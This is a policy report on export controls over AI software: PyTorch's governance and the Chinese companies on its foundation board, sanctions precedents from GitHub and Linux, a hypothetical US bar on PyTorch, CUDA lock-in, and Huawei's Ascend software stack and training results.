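Even if the controls had taken effect, they would not have covered PyTorch unless the Commerce Department also changed the exclusion for published software. EDA tools, business software and CUDA were the more likely targets.

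### Why closed software usually gives more hold

Replacement took longest where the software was closed and specialised, and where users needed a steady supply of updates or services:

| Software | What the supplier could still withhold | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code | Nothing, once it was public | Hours to months |
| MATLAB | Licences, updates and support | None for ordinary calculations; up to five years for a close imitation |
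| Google's Android services | Apps, the app store and updates | More than five years, with little success abroad |
| Chip-design software | Licences and regular design files | Still incomplete after seven years at Huawei |
| Business software in Russia | Cloud services, updates and support | About half finished after four years, by the official count |

Open frameworks are closest to the encryption code, since their users already have copies and need no live service.

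Some evidence fits this pattern badly. Russian companies have kept using closed Western products for years without normal support, so the need for updates may take a long time to become urgent. Huawei released a new 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023, four years after it lost normal access to American design tools, though it did not disclose which tools it had used. The encryption controls weakened the products that most people used, even though anyone could download something better.

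The threat of retaliation may deter a country from withholding software, even when others depend heavily on it. The US lifted its broad control on chip-design software after six weeks and never imposed its proposed control on critical software, because China could withhold rare earths in return.

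## Who could withhold an open framework, and what would follow?

MathWorks could lock two universities out of MATLAB because it owned the program. PyTorch has had no single owner in charge since September 2022, when Meta handed it to a new foundation. Power over the project is now split between a board, which handles money and membership, and a group of engineers, who handle the code.

### Who governs PyTorch

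Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) that transferring PyTorch to the foundation would not change the code, the licence or how engineers made technical decisions. Meta had assigned hundreds of engineers to the framework, and at first it also kept control of the board. The foundation's charter gave Meta 1.2 times as many votes in the first year as all the other members combined. That later fell to 0.8 times, and since September 2025 each member representative has had one vote.

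The board approves the budget, sets the foundation's policies and protects the brand. It may not change PyTorch's licence or the rules for contributing code, though it can remove the lead maintainer if four-fifths of the board agree. The Linux Foundation, the board's parent organisation, holds the money and, with an affiliate, the trademarks, and must approve any change to the charter. If the US government wanted to put pressure on PyTorch, it would probably start with the Linux Foundation, because it would need to instruct only one American non-profit.

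PyTorch's engineers have their own hierarchy, in which module maintainers approve changes to one part of the software, core maintainers can overrule them, and a lead maintainer settles disputes the core maintainers cannot. PyTorch's governance rules give these positions to individuals, who keep them if they change employers, so no company can buy one. The core maintainers also administer PyTorch's GitHub account, so within minutes they could remove someone's right to change the code.

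In practice, PyTorch depends on rather few people. Its list of maintainers, last updated in April 2026, has one active maintainer for linear algebra and four retired ones. It still lists Soumith Chintala as lead maintainer, several months after Chintala announced leaving in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025).

The board could deny a Chinese company membership and a vote on spending. The charter allows the board to exclude members only on reasonable grounds that apply to everyone, but a legal order would override that. The maintainers could deny the company code review and reject its changes. A company that lost all of this could still use every version of PyTorch already released.

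### Chinese companies on the board

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation at the top level of membership in October 2023, which gave it a seat on the board (PyTorch Foundation, 2023). Alibaba Cloud followed in May 2026, according to *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member* (Mitchell, 2026). The foundation presented Alibaba Cloud again in Shanghai on 8 September, when it announced that Cambricon had also joined.

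Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each have a seat on the board and another on the Technical Advisory Council, which coordinates the foundation's projects. Cambricon's representatives are Wang Jin, who runs its work on AI frameworks, and Zhu Jing, who maintains its version of PyTorch, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026).

The charter forbids the board to decide which chips PyTorch supports first or how they connect to it, although that article says the board decides both. Top-level membership costs $350,000 a year, and the PyTorch Foundation says that nobody needs it to contribute code. The three Chinese seats carry only three votes on the board, which Nebius, Nscale and Shopify became entitled to join in October.

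Cambricon's code contributions probably matter more than its seats. It has worked on seven parts of PyTorch, including the compiler and the software for training on many chips at once. Its policy is to submit changes to the public version first. A patch can spend months in review, but a company that keeps its changes in a private copy has to repair them whenever PyTorch changes and is always slightly behind. Zhu's team connects Cambricon's chips through the same plug-in mechanism that Huawei uses.

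### Frameworks that one company steers

A company can give everyone access to its software and still decide how the software develops. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) call these access rights and control rights. Google has given away access rights to JAX but kept most of the control rights, and Huawei has done much the same with MindSpore.

This makes JAX easier to withhold than PyTorch. The US government would only have to instruct Google, which could move development onto its private servers the same day. The last public version would still be available under its open-source licence, but most of the people who know the code well probably work at Google, so it would be hard to staff a fork. Google would lose outside contributions but could keep training Gemini as before. But the damage to China would be limited, since Chinese developers mostly use PyTorch.

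China could order Huawei to stop publishing MindSpore just as easily. That would achieve even less, because few developers outside China depend on it.

### What the distributors have blocked

Most developers get PyTorch from GitHub or PyPI, both American-run. In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users there lost their private repositories (folders that hold projects) and their paid accounts, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access*. Visitors to these places could also lose access until they left.

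Public code stayed available, and GitHub would restore a private repository if its owner made it public. TechSpot's *GitHub confirms it has blocked developers in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea* reports that restricted users could use the remaining services only for personal purposes. A student in Tehran could therefore still download PyTorch, but an Iranian start-up could no longer use GitHub to develop its products in private.

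GitHub later obtained a licence from the US Treasury to offer Iranians all its services, free and paid. Its policy still limits users in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk to free services such as public repositories. *Trade Compliance*, from GitHub's rival GitLab, forbids customers to send GitLab's software to Russia, Belarus or any organisation on the Entity List, but this rule does not cover the public projects that people store with GitLab.

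People can download packages from PyPI without logging in. PyPI could block Chinese internet addresses, but Tsinghua University in Beijing and Alibaba both run mirrors of the index, which many Chinese developers already use because they are faster.

Hugging Face gives publishers more control by letting them require users to log in and ask for permission before downloading a model, as Meta did with its Llama models. But other users soon uploaded copies of Llama that anyone could download without asking. Requiring permission lets publishers record who downloaded the original, but it doesn't let them control what those users do with the file afterwards.

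China has itself blocked some of these sites. It cut off GitHub for several days in January 2013 and restored access after programmers protested. Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China by normal means since 2023, so developers there use an unofficial mirror or ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent. Chinese companies are nevertheless among the most important publishers of open models. They therefore have several years' practice working without direct access to a major American platform.

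### The Russian maintainers of Linux

The nearest precedent for cutting developers off from an open project comes from Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed 11 Russians from the list of people responsible for parts of the kernel, the system's core program, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. The only reason he gave was "various compliance requirements".

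Bottomley (2024), another maintainer, explained the legal advice in a message to one of the Russians, Serge Semin: nobody whose employer was under US Treasury sanctions could stay on the list, and the project could not ignore American law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the US. Bottomley apologised for how the project had handled the matter and hoped it would not also have to delete code the Russians had already written.

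The delisted Linux maintainers lost their official role in reviewing and approving changes, but they and their employers could still download, change and use Linux. A year earlier, the project had also refused patches from a Russian maintainer, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

The removals also hurt Linux. In *projects are left without maintainers* (2024), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, the reader alison pointed out that some drivers had lost their only maintainer, and that Chinese developers contribute to far more of the kernel than Russians do.

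The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) sets out what its projects may still accept from a sanctioned company. A maintainer may improve an unrequested bug fix from the company and add it to the code, but should not discuss the fix with the sender, because a court might treat the discussion as a service to the company. Accepting a driver that makes the company's own processor work with the project would probably be illegal, even if the company paid someone in another country to submit it.

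This advice suggests a way to restrict PyTorch without changing the export rules. If the Treasury put Huawei or Cambricon under full sanctions, PyTorch's American maintainers would probably have to stop reviewing that company's code and refuse changes that helped its chips. Huawei would keep its backend, which is in a separate plug-in, but would lose the ability to change the shared code that the plug-in relies on.

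### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer can also publish software or a model under a licence that allows some uses and forbids others. The licence for BLOOM, a language model from 2022, requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its list of forbidden uses. Such a licence is not open source by the usual definition, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude any group of people or field of work.

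The owner can enforce these terms only against people it can find and sue. Meta's terms for Llama 2 forbade military use, but researchers linked to China's army built a military intelligence tool with it and described the tool in a 2024 paper. Meta said they had no permission, but it had no practical way to take the model back and would have had to pursue the researchers in a Chinese court.

PyTorch's maintainers could release the next version under a licence that forbade use in China, though contributors who objected could keep publishing their own work under the old licence. A large company with American customers and property, such as Alibaba, might well obey the new licence, but a Chinese military laboratory would have little reason to do so. Nobody outside the laboratory could tell from a finished model which version of PyTorch it was trained with.

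### If the United States barred PyTorch to China

No country has tried to withhold an open framework, so this scenario is hypothetical. Suppose the Commerce Department ends PyTorch's exclusion from export rules as published software, and the decision survives legal challenges. The department then bars Americans from sending new versions to China or working on the code with Chinese companies. To comply, the foundation moves the code to a private site.

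#### The first day

Chinese training runs would continue, because PyTorch has no licence check. Engineers could install the latest public version from a mirror. Anyone who had cloned the repository would also have its history, including who changed each line and when.

Alibaba would be especially well prepared. According to the PyTorch Foundation, the company maintains its own version of PyTorch, which closely follows the public one, for internal use and for its cloud customers.

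Chinese engineers would lose their accounts on the project and any patches awaiting review. Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon would lose their seats at the foundation. It would no longer receive their fees, which total $1.05 million a year at the current price, less than it costs to test PyTorch for one month.

#### The first months

Chinese companies would start a fork. They would need a new name, because the Linux Foundation holds the trademark. Agreeing on who ran the fork might be the hardest part, because Huawei and Cambricon compete to sell chips, and Huawei also has MindSpore to promote.

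The money would be easier to find. Testing on the present scale costs about $18 million a year. Employing 300 engineers at $200,000 each to work on the fork would bring the total to $78 million a year, about 3% of the expected cost of ByteDance's build-out of chips in Malaysia. Both staffing figures are guesses, but even if they were several times too low, the largest Chinese companies could pay.

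Experience would be harder to replace. Engineers at Meta, Nvidia and AMD would no longer contribute fixes to the fork or review its changes. Chinese engineers know the parts that connect to their chips very well, but they would have to learn some of the other parts by reading the code. They would miss more bugs while they were learning.

New American versions would probably leak as well. PyTorch has 12,000 contributors at more than 2,000 institutions, according to 凤凰网, and only one contributor would need to pass on a copy. Chinese companies with business in the US might avoid leaked code for fear of penalties. Others could use it freely, though combining it with their own changes would take more work with each release.

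#### Later years

The fork and the original would slowly become incompatible. A model written for one might need changes to run on the other, and Chinese developers would find it harder to use research code from abroad. The fork's managers would have a strong reason to limit the differences, because their users would want to run foreign models and libraries without rewriting them.

Chip support would divide too. Cambricon and Huawei would put their best work into the fork, where it would no longer need American reviewers' approval. Nvidia and AMD would support the American version. The fork might therefore run badly on Nvidia's newest chips, but export controls already keep most of those out of China. This would matter more to Chinese companies that rent such chips abroad.

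Suppose after a few years the fork was 10% slower on the same hardware, so utilisation fell from 40% to 36%. The 90-day training run in the earlier example would take 100 days. A large company could accept the delay. A small one without engineers to repair its software might have more trouble, as Russian companies did with open-source programs, but it could pay Alibaba or Huawei for a supported version.

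### What a bar would cost the United States

PyTorch would lose the work of its Chinese contributors, though it is unclear how much of the code they write. American companies would have to replace the fixes they now get for free, and some modules might lose their only active maintainer, as happened with the Linux drivers.

The US would also lose influence over how AI software connects to chips. Cambricon wants PyTorch to treat all chips more uniformly, so that developers can change hardware without rewriting their code. It now has to persuade maintainers who also hear from Nvidia, AMD and Google. With a separate framework, Chinese companies would decide for themselves how the software connects to chips, and could offer the framework abroad along with their hardware. This threat would develop slowly while Huawei has no chips to spare for export.

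A less obvious loss would be information. Chinese chipmakers now discuss their problems with American engineers in public, and the code they submit shows which features their hardware supports and where they need help. Much of this discussion and code would move to private channels or Chinese websites.

Other countries might then worry about their own access. Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argues in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that broad and unpredictable controls could lead even allies to build alternatives outside American influence. Hoefer does not estimate how many would.

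The June 2026 order against Anthropic provides a little evidence. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that the 18 days without Anthropic's two models helped Chinese developers of open-weight alternatives and showed other countries that Washington had a "kill switch". R Street generally opposes this kind of regulation, and 18 days is a short time to measure a change in the market. But a customer who worried about losing a hosted model would have even more reason to worry about losing the framework that all its models depend on.

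### The best case for a bar

Barring China from an open framework would make most sense to a government that expected the next few months to decide who leads in AI. Even a short disruption could then be valuable, and the damage to American influence in later years would matter less. But the bar would have the least effect in those first months, when China's existing copies would be newest. Such a government would gain more by tightening chip controls, which limit training immediately.

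An export ban might do more good if American engineers were about to make PyTorch much faster, because China would not automatically get the improvements. But the companies that discovered them could keep them private without an export rule, as leading AI companies already do with much of their training software.

The most convincing proposal for withholding is much narrower, and would target help for Chinese chips rather than the framework itself. Developers stay with Nvidia partly because moving their code is expensive. Every improvement that helps PyTorch work as well on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's makes moving cheaper, and American maintainers now review such improvements for free. Ending these reviews would make Huawei's chips less attractive without taking PyTorch away from anyone. Huawei would then have to maintain its own changes to the shared code, roughly as Alibaba already does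 with its edition of PyTorch.

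## How strong a hold does Nvidia's CUDA software give?

CUDA is the best candidate for a control point in the software stack. Nvidia alone decides who gets the next version, and most PyTorch users depend on CUDA even if they have never written code for it.

CUDA largely keeps customers on Nvidia's chips, although leaving has become easier. It does not follow that withholding CUDA would let Nvidia or the US government cripple chips someone already has.

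### The parts of CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that scientists could run ordinary calculations on graphics chips. Its core is C++ with additions for writing kernels. A compiler turns each kernel into an intermediate code called PTX, and then into instructions for a particular generation of chip. The driver can also do the last step, so a program can run on chips that did not exist when it was compiled.

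Most AI developers never write such kernels. They rely on Nvidia's libraries, including cuBLAS, NCCL and cuDNN, which handles common neural-network operations. Nvidia also supplies profilers, which record what each part of a chip is doing so that engineers can see why a kernel is slow.

### Why customers stay with Nvidia

Nvidia's engineers have spent nearly two decades tuning these libraries, and competitors have not fully caught up. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models, which choose posts and adverts, to AMD's MI350X. The chip has almost the same peak speed as Nvidia's B200, but matrix multiplications took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. One reason is that the AMD chip has no circuits for one of the number formats Meta uses. Another is that AMD's library was less mature than cuBLAS, especially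 for matrices with irregular shapes.

Code written for Nvidia's chips also often depends on details of their hardware. Nvidia's chips run threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32, while AMD's use groups of 64. A kernel written for groups of 32 may therefore leave part of an AMD chip idle. Meta found a similar problem in AMD's communication library, where one protocol wrote data in 128-byte blocks although the chip handles it in 64-byte lines. Switching to a 64-byte protocol doubled the speed of some transfers.

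Many companies have also built their own software on CUDA. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider article, describes millions of lines of company code that would be expensive to move off CUDA. Internal Amazon documents called CUDA a major obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's own AI chips. Bruegel puts Nvidia's profit margin on chips at 70% to 80%. This margin suggests customers will pay a lot to avoid switching, though they are also paying for very good hardware.

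CUDA's hold is weaker for running models than for training them. Engineers can tune the software for one finished model, but researchers try a huge number of designs during training and need all of them to run reasonably fast without special tuning. Meta started running models on AMD chips in 2024, but the MI350X is the first AMD chip it has used for large-scale training.

### What a chip owner would lose without CUDA updates

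If Nvidia stopped supplying CUDA to a Chinese company that already had 10,000 H100s, the chips would still work the next day. Once downloaded, CUDA runs without an internet connection and without checking for Nvidia's permission each time it starts. Chinese mirrors of PyPI also hold copies of the Nvidia libraries that PyTorch uses.

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement for CUDA, allows the company to end the agreement if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country. Users there would have to stop using the software, destroy their copies and, if Nvidia asked, certify in writing that they had done so. As with other restrictive licences, termination would mainly affect companies with American business to protect.

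The real loss would be future updates:

| What the owner stops getting | Effect on the chips it already has | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Support for new chips | None | When the owner obtains a newer generation |
| Fixes for bugs and security flaws | Known faults remain | When a fault affects the owner's work |
| Faster libraries | Speed stays the same while competitors' speed improves | Gradually |
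| Versions that new public software needs | Older software still runs | When a useful program requires a newer CUDA |

For a company cut off from Nvidia's updates, the biggest loss in the first year or two is probably faster libraries. In the 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia trained a version of GPT-3 on 512 H100s 27% faster than it had a year earlier, mostly because of better software. A similar improvement would let a competitor with the updates finish a 90-day training run in 71 days. Such gains usually shrink as a chip gets older, because engineers find the easy ones first.

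People outside Nvidia write and publish some of the best new kernels. FlashAttention-3, a kernel for the attention step in language models, reaches up to 75% of an H100's peak speed, compared with about 35% for the previous version. But it needs CUDA 12.3 or later, so a company with an older version of CUDA would have to adapt the kernel or do without it.

Bugs would be a nuisance because the company could not easily repair a closed library, but it could avoid the faulty function or write a replacement in Triton. Even now, customers have no guarantee of fixes, because the licence does not require Nvidia to provide updates.

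Newer chips need newer software. Nvidia added support for its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in CUDA 12.8. Anyone who smuggled B200s into China would need that version or a later one, but getting the software would be much easier than getting the chips.

### Translating CUDA programs for other chips

AMD's alternative to CUDA is a programming interface called HIP, which copies CUDA's closely enough that a tool can convert most code automatically. For example, the command `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the chip, becomes `hipMalloc`. The converted program usually works, but it may be slow.

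Meta's engineers had to do a lot more work to make their converted programs fast. Some kernels ran more than ten times slower on the MI350X than on the B200. In these kernels, thousands of threads were adding to the same number in memory, and the AMD chip's eight smaller pieces of silicon had to coordinate every update. The engineers changed one of these kernels so that each block of threads added up its own total and then updated the shared number once, which made the kernel about four times faster. They also used the AMD chip's larger memory to process more data at once and to avoid recalculating intermediate results. Together, these changes raised one model's training speed by half.

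After tuning, the AMD chips averaged 101% of the B200's training speed across ten of Meta's models. The individual results ranged from 82% to 130%.

The comparison is tilted slightly towards AMD. Some of the paper's authors work there, and Meta ran the AMD chips at 1,000 watts but limited its B200s to 750 instead of their usual 1,000 so that it could air-cool them. Zhang and colleagues also report no speeds for training large language models, although Meta has trained some on more than 2,000 of the AMD chips. Language models depend heavily on matrix multiplication, where AMD was still behind. Even so, Meta now trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of these chips. It would be unlikely to do so if moving away from CUDA were impractical.

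The paper gives no cost for the move, but it has 58 authors, so most companies probably lack the resources for such a project. The next company should find the move easier, because Meta and AMD added their improvements to the public versions of PyTorch, Triton and ROCm.

Unlike HIP, a compatibility layer runs a compiled CUDA program on another chip without needing the source code. The best known is ZLUDA, which Intel and AMD each supported for a time. Its developers have to imitate every CUDA function a program might use, and Nvidia keeps adding more.

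Nvidia tries to prevent this through its licence, which bars users from decompiling the compiler's output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the clause has appeared in installed copies since CUDA 11.6 and that the likely targets are ZLUDA and some Chinese chipmakers.

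The clause binds only people and companies that have accepted the licence, though it would be hard to build and test a compatibility layer without installing CUDA. The clause does not cover HIP's method, which starts from the developer's own source code. Another clause could cause more trouble because it lets developers use the toolkit only for applications that will run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would struggle to enforce either clause against a Chinese chipmaker.

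### Code that runs on more than one kind of chip

Developers can avoid much of this work by writing kernels in a language not tied to Nvidia. In Triton, the programmer describes what to do with whole blocks of numbers, and the compiler works out the details for each chip. TileLang, which began at Peking University, takes a similar approach. *TileLang* (2025) reports tests on two Nvidia chips and one from AMD.

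Developers who choose Triton do not necessarily lose speed on Nvidia's own chips. In *TileBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote kernels for 45 common operations and timed them on a B200. The Triton kernels averaged 2.02 times the speed of PyTorch's standard versions. Kernels in cuTile, a comparable language from Nvidia, averaged 1.58 times, though cuTile was faster than Triton on some operations that make heavy use of the chip's matrix circuits.

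Cui and colleagues did not test other chips, but Meta has run one of its Triton attention kernels on AMD's MI350X. The kernel worked straight away but took 1.47 milliseconds. After engineers adjusted it for AMD's hardware, it took 0.59 milliseconds and was faster than on Nvidia's B200. A portable language therefore saves developers from rewriting a kernel, but they still have to tune it.

A framework can let developers write code without dealing with the chip at all. JAX developers write ordinary Python, and Google's XLA compiler translates it for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Using TPUs has been harder with PyTorch. Google first brought PyTorch to TPUs in 2020, but developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, wait a long time for the compiler and do without PyTorch's usual way of running one operation at a time.

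Google and Meta started again in mid-2025 and published the result, TorchTPU, in October 2026. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) says that moving a model can now be as simple as changing the word "cuda" to "tpu". TorchTPU supports about 450 PyTorch operations, and its developers checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run on it. Reaching full speed still takes extra work because developers often choose a model's dimensions to suit Nvidia's chips.

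Google reports up to 52% utilisation when training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and has tested the training software on as many as 8,000 TPUs, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). The utilisation figure is good, though Google chose the test. Amazon has released a trial version of a similar backend for its Trainium chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

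### Large companies that train without CUDA

Some of the best AI models are already built using chips that do not use CUDA. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs. Anthropic started with Nvidia's chips but by 2025 had moved most of its computing to other hardware, mainly Amazon's Trainium, according to Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. Anthropic has also agreed to take two gigawatts' worth of AMD's next chips, starting in 2027, though perhaps not for training (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). Google has begun to sell TPUs to other companies, and some now run in Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

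Google designs the TPU and writes its compiler, and Anthropic is such a large customer that chipmakers have good reason to help it. A smaller company lacks these advantages, has fewer engineers and saves less by moving away from CUDA, so CUDA has a stronger hold on it. But AI is starting to do some of the work of moving software to other chips. Anthropic reported that its AI had cut the time needed to prepare one task for an AMD chip from as much as a year to about three days (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*).

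CUDA's hold is strongest on the companies a government would worry about least, because the developers of the most capable models are best able to stop using it.

### Should the US sell chips to keep China on CUDA?

In July 2025 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Nvidia has made much the same case. About half of the world's leading AI developers work in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants China's market share to secure the future of CUDA*, and if they cannot get Nvidia's chips they will write software for another company's.

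On this view, every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys takes a sale from Huawei. It also leaves Huawei with fewer developers to find bugs in its software and write kernels for it. Nvidia can spend the extra revenue on better chips, and the US keeps some influence over an industry that would otherwise become independent. Nvidia profits from these sales, but that does not make the argument wrong.

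Just Security rejects the argument. It compares a chip to a generator, since the manufacturer cannot control what it powers once the customer has it, and the customer can later replace it with another brand. The Chinese government is determined to replace American chips anyway, and has used energy-efficiency rules and security warnings to discourage companies from buying some of them. Selling chips would therefore make Chinese AI more capable now without creating lasting dependence.

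The critics have the better case at present, mainly because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. While that lasts, an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Nvidia would take customers from Huawei only if Huawei could make more chips than Chinese companies wanted to buy.

Dependence on CUDA would also give the US less influence than the word "addicted" implies. A Chinese company could keep using its Nvidia chips with the software it had, so the US could threaten only to withhold future chips and updates. Each threat would give Chinese companies another reason to prepare to do without Nvidia. They could also write their models in PyTorch and their kernels in Triton or TileLang, which would let them use Nvidia's chips now and switch to other chips later with less work.

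The years before the 2022 controls offer some support to both sides. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip in 2019 and released its MindSpore software framework as open source in 2020, when other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best products. Free sale of Nvidia's chips therefore did not stop a Chinese rival from appearing, though Huawei had its own reasons to hurry because it had just been put on the Entity List. But most Chinese AI companies kept using Nvidia until the controls made that difficult. The controls probably did little to start work on a replacement but greatly increased demand for it.

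It may be too late to reverse this. Bruegel reports that Nvidia said in May 2026 it had largely conceded China's AI chip market to Huawei. DeepSeek added support for Huawei's chips to a new model in September 2025, soon after the US had agreed to license H20 sales again. The timing is only weak evidence that H20 sales make no difference, because the Chinese government was discouraging H20 purchases then.

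The new H200 licences should provide a better test. If Lutnick and Nvidia are right, Chinese companies that receive H200s will put less work into Huawei's software and release fewer models that run on Ascend chips at launch, and Huawei may eventually have chips it cannot sell. If the critics are right, the same companies will train on H200s but keep adapting their code for Ascend, and Huawei will still sell every chip it makes.

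Just Security suggests renting computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips, because an American supplier can cut off a rented service at any time. This would give the US much more control than CUDA does, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained. The US has since moved in the opposite direction, with the November 2026 rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

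## How far have Chinese developers replaced American AI software?

Chinese developers have tried replacing every layer of American AI software from the framework down. They have also tried keeping PyTorch, since they already have copies, and replacing the closed Nvidia software beneath it. Huawei is doing both. By the end of 2026, its software was good enough to train large models and to run DeepSeek's models for the public, though most developers would still find Nvidia's CUDA much easier to use.

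### Replacing every layer

The Chinese government worried early about dependence on foreign frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and the 2017 national AI plan called for a domestic open-source deep-learning platform. The worry became more concrete in May 2019, when the US put Huawei on the Entity List. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) describes this as the point when many Chinese technology companies realised that a chip or an operating system could suddenly become a barrier. Huawei released MindSpore as open source in 2020, and the 2021 national five-year plan listed deep-learning frameworks among its AI priorities.

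A company that writes both the framework and the chip software can design them to work well together. *AcOrch* (2026) cites benchmarks in which Ascend chips ran faster with MindSpore than with PyTorch. But researchers publish most new models as PyTorch code, so a MindSpore user often has to translate a model's code before trying it.

Using a Chinese framework does not end a developer's dependence on Nvidia either. Baidu trained its ERNIE 4.5 models with PaddlePaddle in 2025, but on Nvidia's chips. It had replaced the framework, which is the layer the US would find hardest to withhold, but still relied on the layers beneath it.

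### How PyTorch runs on Ascend

Huawei's second approach lets developers keep their PyTorch code. PyTorch's dispatcher has a spare slot, called PrivateUse1, for chips that the main project does not support, and Huawei's plug-in, torch_npu, uses it. A matrix multiplication on an Ascend chip then goes to a kernel from CANN instead of Nvidia's cuBLAS. CANN also supplies a compiler, the runtime that launches the kernel, and HCCL, the library Ascend chips use to exchange data. PyTorch still records the operation for training in the usual way, because it does so before the operation reaches the backend.

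Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can be easy at first. The engineers who built *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that interprets and generates images, added an import that redirects PyTorch's CUDA commands to Huawei's runtime, so they did not have to replace "cuda" throughout their code. But they had to rebuild part of the image decoder, which relied on a FlashAttention package that does not exist for Huawei's Ascend chips. They also had to replace a Triton kernel in the mixture-of-experts layers with a Huawei routine.

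The plug-in has another weakness, according to McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, because it sits outside PyTorch's main code. PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against the plug-in, so a new version of PyTorch may break it. Users complained in 2025 that CANN was unstable and that they could rarely find solutions online. One developer called working with the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls". Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them move their code, much as Nvidia had helped CUDA's first users.

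Huawei began to open CANN's source code in August 2025, which should let outsiders find and fix more of the faults. But in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) still had a lot of trouble almost a year later running two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, and Huawei's plug-in for it.

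Yu had to make twelve changes to the plug-in's source code to get the models working. One bug corrupted the model's output without causing a crash whenever the model was split into successive stages on different chips. Kernels also failed under heavy load with error codes that Yu could not trace to a cause. A separate program therefore checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One model worked best with about four streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

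Some useful PyTorch features were missing. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers had to switch off PyTorch's compiler because it did not support Ascend. The software Yu tested in 2026 still could not use TorchInductor to merge operations into faster kernels.

Yu tested unusually demanding models on only one machine, and Huawei may have fixed many of these bugs since. Both models eventually gave correct answers. Yu concludes that the main burden of using Ascend is engineers' time rather than hardware.

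### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei gave the most detailed early account of training a very large model on Ascend. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips and reached 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Training speed rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, a factor of 2.4. The extra chips account for a factor of 1.5 and better utilisation for a factor of 1.6.

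The engineers first looked for a model that suited the chip. An Ascend chip calculates quickly relative to how fast it moves data, so it works best on models with wide layers, which need more calculation for each piece of data moved. The team simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one of the fastest. The simulated time per training step was within about 10% of the time they later measured.

To reduce the time that chips spent waiting, they then separated the data traffic within each machine from the slower traffic between machines, and ran both while the chips were calculating. To save memory, they recalculated some intermediate results and temporarily moved others to the host computer. They also moved experts between chips during training, so that the chips with the most heavily used experts did not delay the others.

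Huawei's chosen design closely resembles DeepSeek's V3, so the two companies' chips can be roughly compared. Both models have 61 layers and use 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,550 tokens a second, and Huawei's chips about 240. Utilisation was about 35% for DeepSeek and 30% for Huawei, which explains only a factor of 1.2 in a gap of more than six. Much of the rest comes from the hardware, because Huawei's Ascend 910B is slower and lacks the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. Huawei's model is also slightly larger, and the two utilisation figures may not count operations in the same way.

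Other companies have since trained large models on Chinese chips. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, worked with Huawei on the models described in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). The largest has over a trillion parameters. In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares it in size to DeepSeek's latest flagship. Meituan is a private company with no chips of its own to promote, so its choice is better evidence than Huawei's that Chinese hardware is practical for training.

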